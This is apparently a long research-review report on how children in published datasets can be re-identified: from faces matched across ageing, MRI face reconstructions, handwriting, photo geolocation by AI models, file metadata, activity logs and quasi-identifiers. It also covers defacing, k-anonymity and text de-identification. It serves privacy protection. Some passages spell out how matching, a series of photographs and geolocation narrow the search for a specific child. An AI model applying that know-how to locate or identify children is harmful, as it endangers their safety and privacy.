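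The user chooses a threshold, and the software declares a match when the score reaches it. Researchers measure two things at that threshold:

- TAR = pairs of pictures of the same person that score at or above the threshold ÷ all pairs of the same person
- FAR = pairs of pictures of different people that score at or above the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people

Raising the threshold lowers both the FAR and the TAR. On the Clarkson pictures of schoolchildren, MagFace had a FAR of 0.1% and a TAR of 95.5% at a threshold of 0.45. At 0.56, the FAR fell to 0.01% and the TAR to 82.3%. If two pictures of Ella taken four years apart scored 0.50, the software would match them at a threshold of 0.45 but not at 0.56. A TAR is therefore informative only alongside its FAR. The TARs below are at a FAR of 0.1% unless otherwise stated.

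### Schoolchildren over eight years

In *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024), Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers tested how often the face recognition model MagFace matched a child's earlier picture to a later one, using 3,831 photographs of 330 children aged 3 to 18. They visited local schools every six months from 2016 to 2023 and photographed the children in classrooms, with the same high-resolution camera and neutral expressions where possible.

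| Age in the earlier picture | Up to 2 years later | 2.5–4 years later | 4.5–6 years later | 6.5–8 years later | Children at the longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 86.7% | 63.1% | 20 |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% | 95.2% | 85.9% | 80.2% | 43 |
| 7.5–9 | 98.3% | 95.7% | 85.7% | 65.6% | 51 |
| 9.5–11 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 39 |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 4 |
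| Average | 98.5% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 71.3% | 157 in total |

The software missed fewer than one pair in 20 after up to four years, about one in eight after up to six, and nearly three in ten after up to eight. The first two columns are fairly reliable because they are based on 65 to 161 children in each age group. The average in the last column gives the group of four children the same weight as the group of 51, but weighting by the number of children would change it only slightly, to 71.9%.

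The differences between age groups at the longest gap are less reliable. Singh and colleagues take the uneven pattern (63%, 80%, 66%, 76%, 72%) as a sign that ageing affects accuracy in complex ways, but small groups seem a simpler explanation. They give a margin of error for each figure, but for the four oldest children it runs only from 69.4% to 75.1%, about as narrow as for the group of 39. One child whose face changed unusually could move the result for four children by far more than that. The calculation probably treated each comparison as separate evidence, although many involved the same child.

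The pictures were also easier to match than most photographs of children. The team removed very blurry images and difficult poses, and Singh and colleagues expect lower accuracy in real use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, accuracy is much lower in uncontrolled settings with uncooperative people, such as on surveillance footage. The Clarkson pictures would resemble school portraits in a scraped dataset, but not snapshots from a birthday party.

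The 87% TAR at six years might be higher with other children or other software. Most of the Clarkson children were white, and Singh and colleagues tested only one matcher. They cite a study of 7,473 Indian children in which a commercial matcher and a well-known research matcher both had TARs above 98%, with gaps of up to six years. They suggest that the children's ethnicity or ages could explain the difference.

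Adults' faces change much more slowly than children's. In *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017), Deb, Nain and Jain matched 90.2% of pairs taken a year apart in CLF, a set of images of 919 children. They cite earlier work in which commercial matchers still recognised 99% of adults after up to 10.5 years, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate used in the tests on children.

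### Children under three

Face matchers do much worse on babies. For *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026) took 630 pictures of 30 children under three. They photographed each child in up to seven sessions over two years, at their laboratory and at a hospital where the children had appointments. MagFace was the best of four matchers at the shortest time gap. The table shows its true accept rate (TAR) for three of the six age groups.

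| Time since the first picture | First picture at 0–6 months | First picture at 1–1.5 years | First picture at 2.5–3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 months | 30.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| 8–12 months | 25.3% | 41.0% | 64.1% |
| 20–24 months | 14.9% | 29.5% | 51.1% |

In the youngest group, the software missed more than two-thirds of the pairs within four months and 85% after about two years. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to how quickly babies' soft tissue develops and how much babies look alike. All four matchers recognised more than 90% of the pairs taken in the same session, but some of those pictures were near-duplicates taken moments apart.

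Matching seems to improve sharply at about the age of three, from 64.7% in the infant study to 97.8% among the Clarkson children first photographed at 3 to 5. Most of that difference may come from the photography. The schoolchildren posed, while the babies sat on a parent's lap with uncontrolled backgrounds and were sometimes crying. The infant study is also very small, with an average of five children in each of its six age groups. However, an earlier study of 314 newborns, infants and toddlers, which Singh and colleagues cite, does support a boundary at about that age. It concluded that face recognition might become feasible for children first photographed at three or older.

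Hossain and colleagues also trained an extra network to ignore signs of age. It takes MagFace's list of numbers, and one part tries to identify the child while another tries to tell which session the picture comes from. The training rewards the network for keeping what helps with the first task and discarding what helps with the second. For the oldest toddlers, this raised the TAR at 20 to 24 months from 51.1% to 63.6%. But they trained the network on 80% of the children and tested it on the rest, about six children across all ages. The gain may be real, but six children are too few to show its size.

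### Training on generated faces

Few datasets follow children for years, partly because collecting them raises the privacy problems described earlier. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) tried to make up for this shortage with computer-generated faces. They trained an image generator on the pictures of 80% of the children in the Clarkson school collection, and used a commercial matcher to discard any generated face that closely resembled a real one. They kept 3,500 generated faces, trained MagFace further on these and the real pictures, and tested it on the remaining 20% of the children.

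The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the software rejects genuine pairs at the same rate as it accepts false ones. For pictures taken three years apart, the reported rate was 2.49% for the original MagFace, 1.83% after extra training on real pictures only, and 0.98% after training on real and generated pictures. For pictures taken six months apart, it fell from 1.18% to 0.07%.

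These figures are not comparable with the TARs above, because an equal error rate of 0.98% means that the software accepts about one in 100 non-matching pairs, roughly ten times as many as at a FAR of 0.1%. The test also stops at three years, when MagFace already recognises most children, so it is unclear whether the method would help at eight years.

Hossain and Schuckers attribute the improvement to the generated faces adding variations of the same identity that the real pictures lack. This is hard to reconcile with their filtering, which removed the generated faces that looked most like the real children. The extra faces may have helped simply by showing the network more young faces. Hossain and Schuckers plan to test the method with other matchers and other collections of children's pictures.

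The Clarkson researchers want to help find missing and abducted children. Better matching of children's faces over time would help, but it would also make it easier to match any earlier picture of a child, including one in a research dataset.

### Why the size of the search matters

TAR and FAR are rates for pairs of pictures, but someone looking for a child usually compares one picture with many. The expected number of false matches is the FAR multiplied by the number of other children in the search. Suppose someone has a picture of Ella taken four years ago and a set of current pictures that includes her. The table uses a FAR of 0.1% and the Clarkson TAR of 95.7%.

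| Other children in the search | Expected false matches | Chance that the software also matches Ella | Share of all matches that are Ella |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 95.7% | About 1% |
| 200 schoolmates | 0.2 | 95.7% | About 83% |
| 25 classmates | 0.025 | 95.7% | About 97% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. In the search of 100,000 children, it returns Ella along with 100 others. In the search of her schoolmates, there is an 82% chance that it matches no other child. Knowing the school therefore makes Ella much easier to identify, and a crest or a caption can reveal the school without any face matching.

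Ageing affects the results less than the size of the group searched. With a picture taken eight years earlier, the true accept rate (TAR) falls to 71.3%, so the software misses Ella about three times in ten. Even then, about 78% of the matches among 200 schoolmates would be her. Searching the larger group produces 500 times as many false matches.

The calculation assumes that the software compares the picture with each face separately and treats every pair alike. Some search systems work differently, and Grother and colleagues found several whose rate of false alarms hardly changed with the size of the database. Investigators also often search without a threshold, asking for a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and looking through them. Grother and colleagues note that people vary widely in how well they do this.

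### Siblings and children of the same age

A FAR is an average over many kinds of pairs, including easy ones such as a toddler and a teenager. Two young children are harder to tell apart. Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million official photographs of 8.49 million people and found more false matches among children and old people, especially the youngest and oldest, than among middle-aged adults.

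One of the more accurate algorithms was tested on visa photographs, with its threshold set so that it wrongly matched 0.01% of all pairs of different people. At that threshold it wrongly matched about 1% of pairs in which both children were aged four or under, and about 0.3% of pairs aged between four and ten. For pairs who also shared a sex and a region of birth, the rates were about 2.5% and 1.3%, both more than 100 times the overall rate.

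NIST's more recent results do not show how much this has improved for children. *FRTE Demographics*, which includes a table last updated in March 2025, measures false matches between people of the same age group, sex and region of birth. Its age comparison is between people over 65 and those aged 20 to 35, and it gives no ratio for young children.

One reason for the higher false match rates is that young children's faces are more alike. Another may be the training data. NIST says false matches can rise for a group that had too few pictures in the training set, and large collections of labelled faces consist mainly of adults.

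These errors make mass searches for children much less useful. At a rate of 1.3%, a search among 100,000 children similar to Ella would produce about 1,300 false matches. But if her year at Thornby Primary has 25 other girls, a search among them would produce only about 0.3 on average. A matcher that is poor at telling children apart can therefore still be useful for searching within a school.

Siblings are likely to cause more errors because they share many facial features, and twins are the extreme case. Grother and colleagues say that research on methods that can tell twins apart might reduce false matches. The Clarkson studies do not report separate results for siblings. Age could add to the confusion, since a picture of a girl at seven may look more like her brother at seven than like her at fifteen.

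A false match with a sibling may harm a child's privacy nearly as much as a correct match, because siblings usually live in the same house and probably go to the same school. A false match with an unrelated child harms a family that never took part in the research. They may have to deal with a stranger who believes their child is the one in the picture.

### Faces rebuilt from head scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the brain can also reveal a person's face. The scan usually records the whole head, including the skin, which ordinary viewing software can display as a three-dimensional face. This face has no skin colour or hair, but it shows the nose, eye sockets and jaw, and it remains in the file after the patient's name is removed.

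*DefaceQA* (2026), a paper on checking whether software has properly hidden the face in a scan, cites an earlier experiment in which face-recognition software matched rebuilt faces to the right photographs in 83% of cases. The volunteers were adults. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification*, matching a known person's photograph to one of a limited set of scans is much easier than searching the world's population for the owner of an unknown scan. The 83% rate comes from the easier task, so it is more relevant to the risk from a parent, colleague or journalist who already knows that a particular child took part, and it does not mean that a stranger could name 83% of the people in a scan library.

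The workshop also discussed whether a head scan counts as a "comparable image" under HIPAA's rule on full-face photographs. If it does, an American hospital using Safe Harbor would have to remove the face before calling the scan de-identified.

Teams can "deface" a scan by deleting or masking the face and leaving the brain. Some software replaces the face instead. *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms* (2025) describes one such program, mri_reface, which aligns the scan with a standard head and substitutes an average face. This keeps the head complete, because programs that measure the brain may make mistakes when part of the head is missing.

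Defacing works well against human viewers. In *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts* (2021), nine people tried to match faces rebuilt from MRI scans to photographs. They correctly identified 64.9% of the original scans, but only 4.3% to 13.6% of the defaced ones, depending on the software. Viewers attempted more matches on scans defaced with pydeface than with the other programs, but only 26% of those attempts were right. Viewers relied mostly on the nose and eyes in the original scans and on eyebrows and skull shape in the defaced ones. Software might use these remaining clues better than people do. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (2024) uses simulations to examine whether the success rates reported for software on defaced scans hold more generally.

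There is less evidence on children's scans. *De-identification procedures for magnetic resonance images* (2021) examines how much de-identification changes brain measurements in people of different ages, but does not report how often anyone could recognise a child. The Clarkson results suggest that a scan of a seven-year-old would become harder to match to new photographs over time, and a face rebuilt without hair or colour is probably harder to match than a portrait from the start. Neither effect is a reason to leave the face in, since defacing takes little effort and protects the child immediately.

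Defacing software may also need different settings for small heads. If its standard head comes from adults, it could line up badly with a toddler's scan and leave part of the face visible. A laboratory that scans young children should display a sample of the defaced scans as three-dimensional faces before releasing the scans.

### How much protection growing up gives

In clear portraits, growing up gives a child photographed at three or older almost no protection from face matching for four years, and only partial protection after eight years. A baby's picture is much harder to match, particularly one taken in the first six months, although the evidence comes from 30 children and difficult photographs. Growing up probably protects teenagers less than younger children as they approach adulthood, because adult faces stay recognisable for a decade or more. The Clarkson studies do not follow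 anyone for more than eight years, so they cannot show whether a picture of a five-year-old still identifies that person at thirty.

How much growing up protects a child from face matching depends on the time between the two photographs being compared, not on how long ago they were taken. If a school website still has a named picture of a child at seven, software can match it to a research picture taken that year as easily when she is twenty as when she was seven.

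A series of pictures can make it easier to match a child's face across a long gap. The Clarkson average was 98.5% for pictures up to two years apart. If a family had posted a picture every two years, four matches in a row would cover eight years. The chance that all four succeed would be about 94% (0.985⁴), compared with 71% for a direct match, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, an unusual face or a poor camera could cause several misses in the same series. Each step could also introduce false matches, so the method would work best in a small group. Even so, parents who share pictures every year remove much of the protection that growth would otherwise give.

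Newer software can match the same pictures more accurately. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier test of several matchers on the Clarkson school collection, with gaps of up to three years. FaceNet, from 2015, had a TAR of 76.0%, and MagFace, from 2021, had 94.9%, so the share of pairs missed fell from 24% to about 5%. The 71.3% at eight years may also rise as software improves.

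## Identification from signatures, handwriting, surroundings and metadata

A team can hide every face in a dataset and still publish a child's name, school or birthday. Most drawings and worksheets never showed a face. Covering a face in a photograph leaves the clothes, the street and the file's metadata intact.

### Names on the front and back of the page

A signature is a direct identifier, but a person can see it and cover it, as the KidsArtBench team did by hand. A solid block is safer than a blur, since software could recover much of the text from blurred licence plates and house numbers. Saving the result as a flat image is also safer, because a PDF or layered file may still contain the name under the block.

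Names on the back of the page are easier to overlook. *God(s) Know(s)* (Konyushkova, Arvanitopoulos and colleagues, 2016) used image analysis on 2,389 children's drawings of God, most by children aged 5 to 15. The children wrote their names on one side of the sheet and drew on the other. According to *Introduction to the Interdisciplinary and Intercultural Project Children's Drawings of Gods* (Brandt, Dandarova Robert and colleagues, 2023), the back also lists the child's gender, date of birth, school and description of the drawing.

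Writing each child's name on the back is a sensible way to keep hundreds of sheets matched to the right child. But a scanner's light passes partly through thin paper, so dark writing on the back can appear faint and reversed in the front image. Someone checking the scans should raise the contrast before deciding that no writing shows through. Putting a black sheet behind the paper reduces the problem, and writing only a code on the back removes it, as long as the team stores the list of names elsewhere.

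### Recognising a writer

Covering a name leaves the rest of the handwriting on the page visible. Writer-recognition software typically cuts out small squares of the image along the pen strokes, converts each into a list of numbers and combines these into one list for the whole sample. It then ranks other samples by how similar their lists are to the first.

Peer, Sablatnig and Kleber (2025), in *Towards the Influence of Text Quantity on Writer Retrieval*, tested three systems that search for handwriting by the same person, using two public collections with 283 and 483 writers. When the best system searched with a whole page, the top result was by the same person 99.2% of the time in one collection and 99.5% in the other. With a single line of about eight words, the best figures were 94.2% and 95.6%.

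The results for single lines somewhat overstate how well the software identifies handwriting. The search set included other lines from the same page, so the software may have matched the pen or the scan as well as the handwriting. The smaller collection also had about 42 lines by each writer, and the software needed to rank only one of them first. A stricter measure, mean average precision, gives a perfect score only if all of a writer's other samples rank above everyone else's. On that measure, the best score in the smaller collection fell from 97.4% for pages to 68.6% for lines, and the best score for single words was about 13%. Many primary school worksheets have at least four lines of writing, which was enough to get above 90% of the whole-page score.

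In *Graph-based Aggregation for Writer Identification and Retrieval*, Pilizar, Peer and Kleber (2026) tried a newer method that also uses the positions of the squares relative to each other. It put the right writer first for about 90% of single lines, which did not improve on the 2025 result. The software relied on the handwriting rather than the words. It was right 89.8% of the time with only the small squares of handwriting, but 0.01% of the time with only a record of which words the person had written. The writers were copying set passages, so their words revealed little about who they were, but a child's own story could reveal much more.

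People may be identifiable from just a few handwritten digits. Hagström, Stanikzai and colleagues (2022), in *Writer Recognition Using Off-line Handwritten Single Block Characters*, collected 4,920 dates of birth that 317 university students had written on quiz sheets. Given ten earlier samples from each student, software correctly identified the writer of a new six-digit date about 94% of the time. However, students have different birthdays, so the software may have relied on the date as well as the handwriting. A second test used false samples, assembled from other people's digits to show the same date, and the equal error rate was above 20%, which is poor. With only one earlier sample per student, the better of two methods included the right person in its top ten guesses 60% of the time.

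Trained examiners also make mistakes when comparing handwriting. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) tested 86 practising document examiners in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*. When two samples came from different writers, the examiners wrongly attributed them to the same person in 3.1% of comparisons. The rate was 8.7% when the writers were twins.

### Children's handwriting

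Very little of this evidence comes from children. The main exception is *Development of Individual Handwriting Characteristics in ~1800 Students* (Hanson, 2016), a project for the US Department of Justice. Pupils in two Minnesota school districts copied the same paragraph each spring for up to three years, starting in grades 2 to 4 (about ages seven to nine). Both districts taught the same handwriting style, so differences between pupils could not come from being taught different styles.

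Software then compared up to 366 pairs of printed samples at a time and gave each pair a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how probable the similarities are if one person wrote both samples divided by how probable they are if two people did. The ratio is positive when the similarities are more probable with one writer and negative when they are more probable with two.

| Samples compared | Average score |
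|---|---|
| Same child, grades 2 and 3 | −15.85 |
| Same child, grades 3 and 4 | −115.05 |
| Same child, grades 2 and 4 | −150.45 |
| Different children, both in grade 2 | −57.69 |
| Different children, both in grade 3 | −87.17 |
| Different children, both in grade 4 | −245.16 |

Hanson concludes from the bottom half of the table that handwriting becomes more individual with age, because different children's writing grew less alike each year. The top half is more reassuring for privacy, because on average the software classified one child's samples from successive years as the work of two people. It also rated a child's samples from grades 3 and 4 as less similar to each other than samples from two different third-graders.

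So a worksheet from one year seems hard to match to a worksheet from the next, at least with this software, which is older and probably tuned to adults. Hanson did not compare two samples that a child wrote in the same year. That comparison matters most if a school displays named work on its website while a research team publishes unnamed work from the same term. The university results suggest that software could match such samples well, but nobody has shown this for seven-year-olds.

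Handwriting can also help identify a child indirectly when there is no other sample to compare it with. *An exploratory study on the handwritten allographic features of multi-ethnic population* links 13 features of letter shapes to the kind of primary school the writer attended. These features could not reveal a child's name, but they could narrow a search in a country where different communities use different schools.

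### Hiding the hand as well as the name

Handwritten work can still reveal who wrote it after names are removed. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) contains 1,334 handwritten solutions by 29 university students. The team removed personal identifiers and calls the data anonymised. But there are about 46 samples per student, so anyone with a named page by one of the students would have a good chance of finding that student's other work. The same would apply to a small class of older schoolchildren.

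Transcribing students' work removes the handwriting completely. *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025) used GPT-5 to transcribe the handwritten solutions of 1,343 students, partly to protect their privacy. The transcripts average about 25 words, or three lines of writing. They preserve the reasoning but lose sketches, crossings-out and visible signs of hesitation, so they can't be used to test whether AI can read children's writing. That requires the images, and controlled access protects the images better than covering names does. *InkShield* (2026) addresses a separate risk, that software could learn to imitate someone's handwriting from published samples.

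### Where a photograph was taken

A school crest, a team shirt with the club's name or a street sign in a photograph can identify a place without any AI inference. Once someone notices these details, they are as simple to crop out or cover as a signature.

Other surroundings only hint at where a photograph was taken, but AI models have become good at using these hints. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how to defend photographs against this, lists the evidence a model should rely on most, including landmarks, text, architecture, road signs, vegetation and terrain. Older systems had to compare a photograph with huge collections of reference photographs. *GeoShield* (2025) reports that general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures are surprisingly accurate without training for the task.

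Researchers measure the accuracy of photo geolocation by the distance between the guessed and true positions. They usually report the share of guesses within 1 km (street level), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). The test most relevant to family photographs is *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), by Luo and colleagues. In its first version, they gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs of people in settings that could reveal private information, and o3 placed 60% of them within a mile of the true position. Street layout and front-yard design were among the most useful clues, and covering such features made the guesses less accurate. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that o3 was far more accurate on such photographs than non-experts.

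Locating a child to within a mile narrows the search much more in the country than in a city. A circle with a one-mile radius covers about 8 square kilometres. At 5,000 people per square kilometre it holds about 40,000 people, and roughly 400 of them are seven years old if each year of age makes up 1% of the population. At 50 people per square kilometre it holds about four seven-year-olds. The circle may also contain only one primary school, and matching a face among a few hundred schoolmates is far easier than among 100,000 children.

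Fifty photographs is a small test, and o3 dates from 2025. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in larger benchmarks: between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. A specialised system could do well partly by recognising the photographer, who tends to take many pictures in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues removed this overlap, two general-purpose models overtook the two leading specialised systems, which fell to third and fourth. They conclude that the usual rankings understate the privacy risk from general-purpose models. This is bad for families because anyone can use such a model, and it does not need the family's other pictures.

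Outdoor scenes are easier to locate than indoor ones. A kitchen or classroom gives few clues to its location, though someone who has been there may recognise it at once. Software that alters the picture can help hide where an outdoor scene is. GeoShield makes small pixel changes that mislead models that infer location, and *GeoCloak* (2026) edits secondary clues while trying to keep the picture's meaning. The pixel changes may have the same weakness as similar methods for faces, which often fail against software they were not designed for. If the research does not need the background, cropping it out is more dependable.

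### Data attached to the file

If the phone or camera stored coordinates in the picture file, they show where the picture was taken. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so a coordinate with five decimal places is precise to about a metre. Rounding it to one decimal place leaves an uncertainty of several kilometres. Most projects don't need the coordinates and can delete them.

Deleting the metadata embedded in an image file takes one command, but a team has to check the finished files. Some formats also store a small preview, which may still show the picture before it was cropped or a face was covered. File names are another common leak. "Marsh_Ella_volcano.jpg" is a direct identifier, and codes that follow the order of the class register let anyone who has the register work out the names. Captions and web addresses can give the school, the event and the year. Audits have found both captions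 and camera data in scraped collections.

Activity times can identify a pupil even without location data. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) examined pseudonymised logs of when secondary pupils used a digital reading system. Four moments of a pupil's activity, each known to the minute, were enough to single out 91.3% of pupils on average. A classmate or a parent might know such moments. The transcribed mathematics solutions described above also include a start and finish time for each problem, so hiding the handwriting did not remove every way to identify the student.

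Children have also been re-identified from activity data rather than images. *Privacy Preservation and Identity Tracing Prevention in AI-Driven Eye Tracking* (2025) cites a study in which machine learning re-identified 69.8% of children and 85.6% of adults in a physical activity survey after health identifiers had been removed. The rate for children was lower but still high for de-identified data.

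### The drawings of God

Each scanned drawing that Konyushkova and colleagues analysed comes with the country, region, type of school (religious or not), age and gender, all of which are indirect identifiers. The collection has since grown to 7,599 images from 11 countries, according to the University of Lausanne's *Drawings of gods*.

The public can see the fronts of the sheets, but only project members can open the backs, the questionnaires and the records that connect a child's drawings, according to University of Lausanne's *Preconfigured search*. Brandt and colleagues asked parents for permission to show the drawings online, and parents could limit access to researchers. Few did, at least in Switzerland, where 1,031 of 1,043 drawings are public, according to University of Lausanne's *Switzerland (1043)*.

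Parents may not have known what they were agreeing to publish. The researchers wanted spontaneous drawings, so the information sheet described an international study in which children would draw pictures and answer questions. A drawing of God from a child at a religious school reveals something about the family's beliefs, which European law treats as especially sensitive.

*A Web-based Database for Drawings of Gods* (Dandarova Robert, Dessart and colleagues, 2016) describes an interface that let anyone search by country, region, age, sex and type of school without logging in. The public page about the Swiss drawings also lists the schools and parishes where researchers collected them. Knowing only the region and type of school might leave tens of thousands of children who could have made a drawing, but a parish group may have had only a dozen.

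DaSCH, the archive that stores the collection, warns in *Anonymization of Personal Data* that weak indirect identifiers can together identify someone, and that putting personal data behind a login does not anonymise it. The restricted backs are therefore still personal data. DaSCH accepts such data if participants consented, so the project depends on the parents' permission.

The terms of use also conflict. An older University of Lausanne search page allows research use only, but the archive record, *Drawings of gods* (Brandt, Serbaeva and colleagues, 2019), has a Creative Commons licence that permits any use, including commercial, with credit and on the same terms.

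### k-anonymity

A team can measure how far its metadata fields narrow the search for a child by finding the smallest group of records that share the same combination of indirect identifiers. If that group has k records, the dataset is k-anonymous.

Suppose a school publishes details of all its 600 pupils, with 50 girls and 50 boys in each of six year groups. Knowing one girl's school year narrows the search for her record to 100 pupils, and knowing her gender narrows it to 50. If the dataset also lists first languages, and she is the only one of those 50 whose first language is Tagalog, her record is unique and k is 1.

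Suppose also that ten of the 50 speak a first language other than English, and that the school has one Tagalog speaker in each of its six years, alternating between girls and boys. The girl is in Year 3.

| Fields released | Pupils who share her record, including her |
|---|---|
| School year, gender, first language | 1 |
| Three-year band, gender, first language | 2 |
| Three-year band, first language | 3 |
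| School year, gender, "English" or "other" | 10 |
| Three-year band, gender, "English" or "other" | 30 |
| School year, gender | 50 |
| Three-year band, gender | 150 |

Age bands alone give her little protection because her rare language still singles her out. They give none to the Tagalog-speaking boy in Year 2, who is still the only such boy in his band, so k stays at 1 in the second row. Merging the rare languages helps far more. *Quantitative analysis of handwriting kinematics in primary and lower secondary school children*, a study of 707 Italian pupils, recorded the language spoken at home only as Italian or other. This grouping had a scientific purpose, since lessons were in Italian, but it also protects the pupils.

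The Japanese part of the drawings collection, which began with about 142 drawings from four areas and two types of school, shows the same effect on real fields. If the ages ran from 5 to 15, there would be 176 possible combinations of area, type of school, age and gender (4 × 2 × 11 × 2). If the children were spread randomly across these combinations, about 45% would be the only child with theirs. Konyushkova and colleagues used five age bands in their analysis, and publishing those instead of exact ages would cut the share to about 17%. Dropping the area as well would bring it below 0.1%.

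Using age bands would have limited the research little. Konyushkova and colleagues tested how the position of the drawing on the page changed with age and concluded that three age groups were enough. Region was more useful to them, at least in Russia, where they compared Buryatia and Saint Petersburg because their religious traditions differ.

A child who is unique in a dataset is not necessarily identifiable. Thousands of nine-year-old girls attend public schools in Tokyo, and a stranger would not know which of them drew the picture. But the teacher and any classmate who remembers the session know who took part. Researchers ran the sessions in groups of ten children or fewer, so a group might include only one nine-year-old girl.

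### When the image itself is distinctive

k-anonymity counts only the fields that a team puts in the calculation, and teams usually leave out the picture. Every drawing is different, so for a teacher or classmate who has seen it before, k is 1 even if the only fields are "girl" and "primary school".

To identify a child from a drawing, a stranger would have to connect it to others by the same child, and style may help. Harrison and Mathewson found that most four-year-olds already have a distinctive way of drawing. The subject of a drawing can reveal even more. One boy in the Swiss collection drew a caravan because the word "god" made him think of family holidays. A family friend could still recognise that if the dataset used broader age bands.

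Collecting several drawings from the same child adds to the risk. In one part of Russia, 125 children took part at least twice and 68 of them a third time, over six or seven years. Someone who recognised one drawing and could open the restricted records would also find that child's other drawings.

A dataset can also reveal private information about a child who cannot be singled out from a large group. If ten girls have matching records and all attended a religious school, a neighbour who knows that a particular girl is among the ten learns that she did too. The EDPB's draft guidance treats this kind of inference as a separate test of anonymity, and a high k does not guarantee that a dataset will pass it.

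Releasing measurements instead of the drawings of God would be one safer option. Konyushkova and colleagues calculated the amount of colour in each row of the image to find out whether children place God high on the page. Other researchers could repeat that test using only the row averages, age bands and countries, but they could not find out what the child had drawn, such as an old man, a light or a caravan.

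## Removing identifiers from text by and about minors

Research images often come with text, such as a teacher's comment or a child's explanation of a drawing. Other datasets contain only text, such as essays, tutoring chats, transcripts and clinical notes. A team can read a thousand short statements like those in KidsArtBench and remove names by hand, but it needs software for a million web captions or several thousand tutoring sessions.

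### Finding names and replacing them

Software finds identifiers in three main ways, and many teams combine them. Rules match fixed patterns, such as the form of an email address, or compare words with lists of names. A tagger is a neural network trained on texts in which people marked the identifiers, and it labels each word in a new text as a name, a place or neither. A team can also instruct a general-purpose language model to mark every identifier, and can train it further on marked examples. The team then deletes the marked text or replaces it with a label or a realistic substitute.

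Suppose Ella Marsh's teacher types this comment beside her mathematics worksheet:

> Ella and Omar did well on Pascal's triangle, and ella explained why 12/4 is 3. Mrs Khan at Thornby says she has been quieter since the fire.

The comment contains five identifiers: "Ella", "Omar", "ella", "Khan" and "Thornby". The software marks four of them but misses "ella", which the teacher typed without a capital. It also wrongly marks the mathematician's name "Pascal" and mislabels "12/4" as a date.

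| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete | and did well on 's triangle, and ella explained why is 3. Mrs at says she has been quieter since the fire. |
| Label | NAME and NAME did well on NAME's triangle, and ella explained why DATE is 3. Mrs NAME at SCHOOL says she has been quieter since the fire. |
| Substitute | Maya and Leo did well on Carter's triangle, and ella explained why 9 June is 3. Mrs Bell at Westfield says she has been quieter since the fire. |

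Researchers score such software with two measures:

- Precision = correctly marked items ÷ all marked items, here 4 ÷ 6, or 67%
- Recall = identifiers found ÷ all identifiers in the text, here 4 ÷ 5, or 80%

The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here.

The two wrong marks spoil a sentence about mathematics, but the team can correct them from the original. The missed "ella" matters more, because nobody can remove the name from copies that other people have downloaded. F1 does not reflect this difference because it weights precision and recall equally.

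Replacing names with realistic invented ones makes any real names that were missed harder to spot. In the labelled version, "ella" is obviously real, but in the last version a stranger cannot tell whether Ella or Maya is the invented name. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which experts searched substituted texts for real identifiers that the software had missed. The experts found only 26.8% of them, and 62.8% of the items they suspected were not real identifiers.

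Replacing real names with invented ones works less well when a name recurs. If the software changes Ella to Maya nineteen times but misses one instance, Ella is probably the real name.

### Mathematics mistaken for personal details

Numbers are particularly hard to handle in tutoring chats because de-identification tools can mistake them for identifiers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 sessions from an American tutoring platform, with 115,620 messages. The platform had already cleaned them with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines rules with a tagger. Presidio had apparently mistaken the digits after a decimal point for a driving licence number, and the 180 in "180/pi" for a course number, and removed both.

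The platform's rules did not allow it to share the originals, so Zhou and colleagues worked from the redacted text. They had a language model read each redaction in context, judge whether it hid a real identifier, look for identifiers that Presidio had missed, and write plausible substitutes. Three researchers checked its output on 100 sessions and revised the instructions until they had fixed at least 95% of the errors they found. They then ran the model on all 1,000 sessions to produce MathEd-PII, a public test set with 1,995 marked identifiers, of which 1,424 are names.

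About 65% of the messages that the platform had redacted contained a wrong redaction. Of the wrong redactions, 55.5% were in mathematics-heavy passages, which made up 36.6% of the text. Some were names of fictional characters in word problems, such as an "Alex" who has five apples. The platform had also missed identifiers in 201 messages, including 159 names. Children often skip capitals when typing in a chat window, and in a made-up example from Zhou and colleagues, Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but misses it in "hey olivia".

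Zhou and colleagues then tested Presidio and six language models on the new set. The basic instruction was to mark 17 kinds of identifier. A second version included a warning that numbers might be mathematics, and a third specified whether each message came from a mathematics-heavy passage. They tried the second and third versions only on the best model from each company.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
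|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, larger standard tagger | 25.4% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Presidio, transformer tagger | 23.0% | 78.1% | 0.355 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, basic | 91.1% | 73.0% | 0.810 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, mathematics warning | 90.5% | 72.0% | 0.802 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, passage labels | 93.4% | 73.0% | 0.820 |
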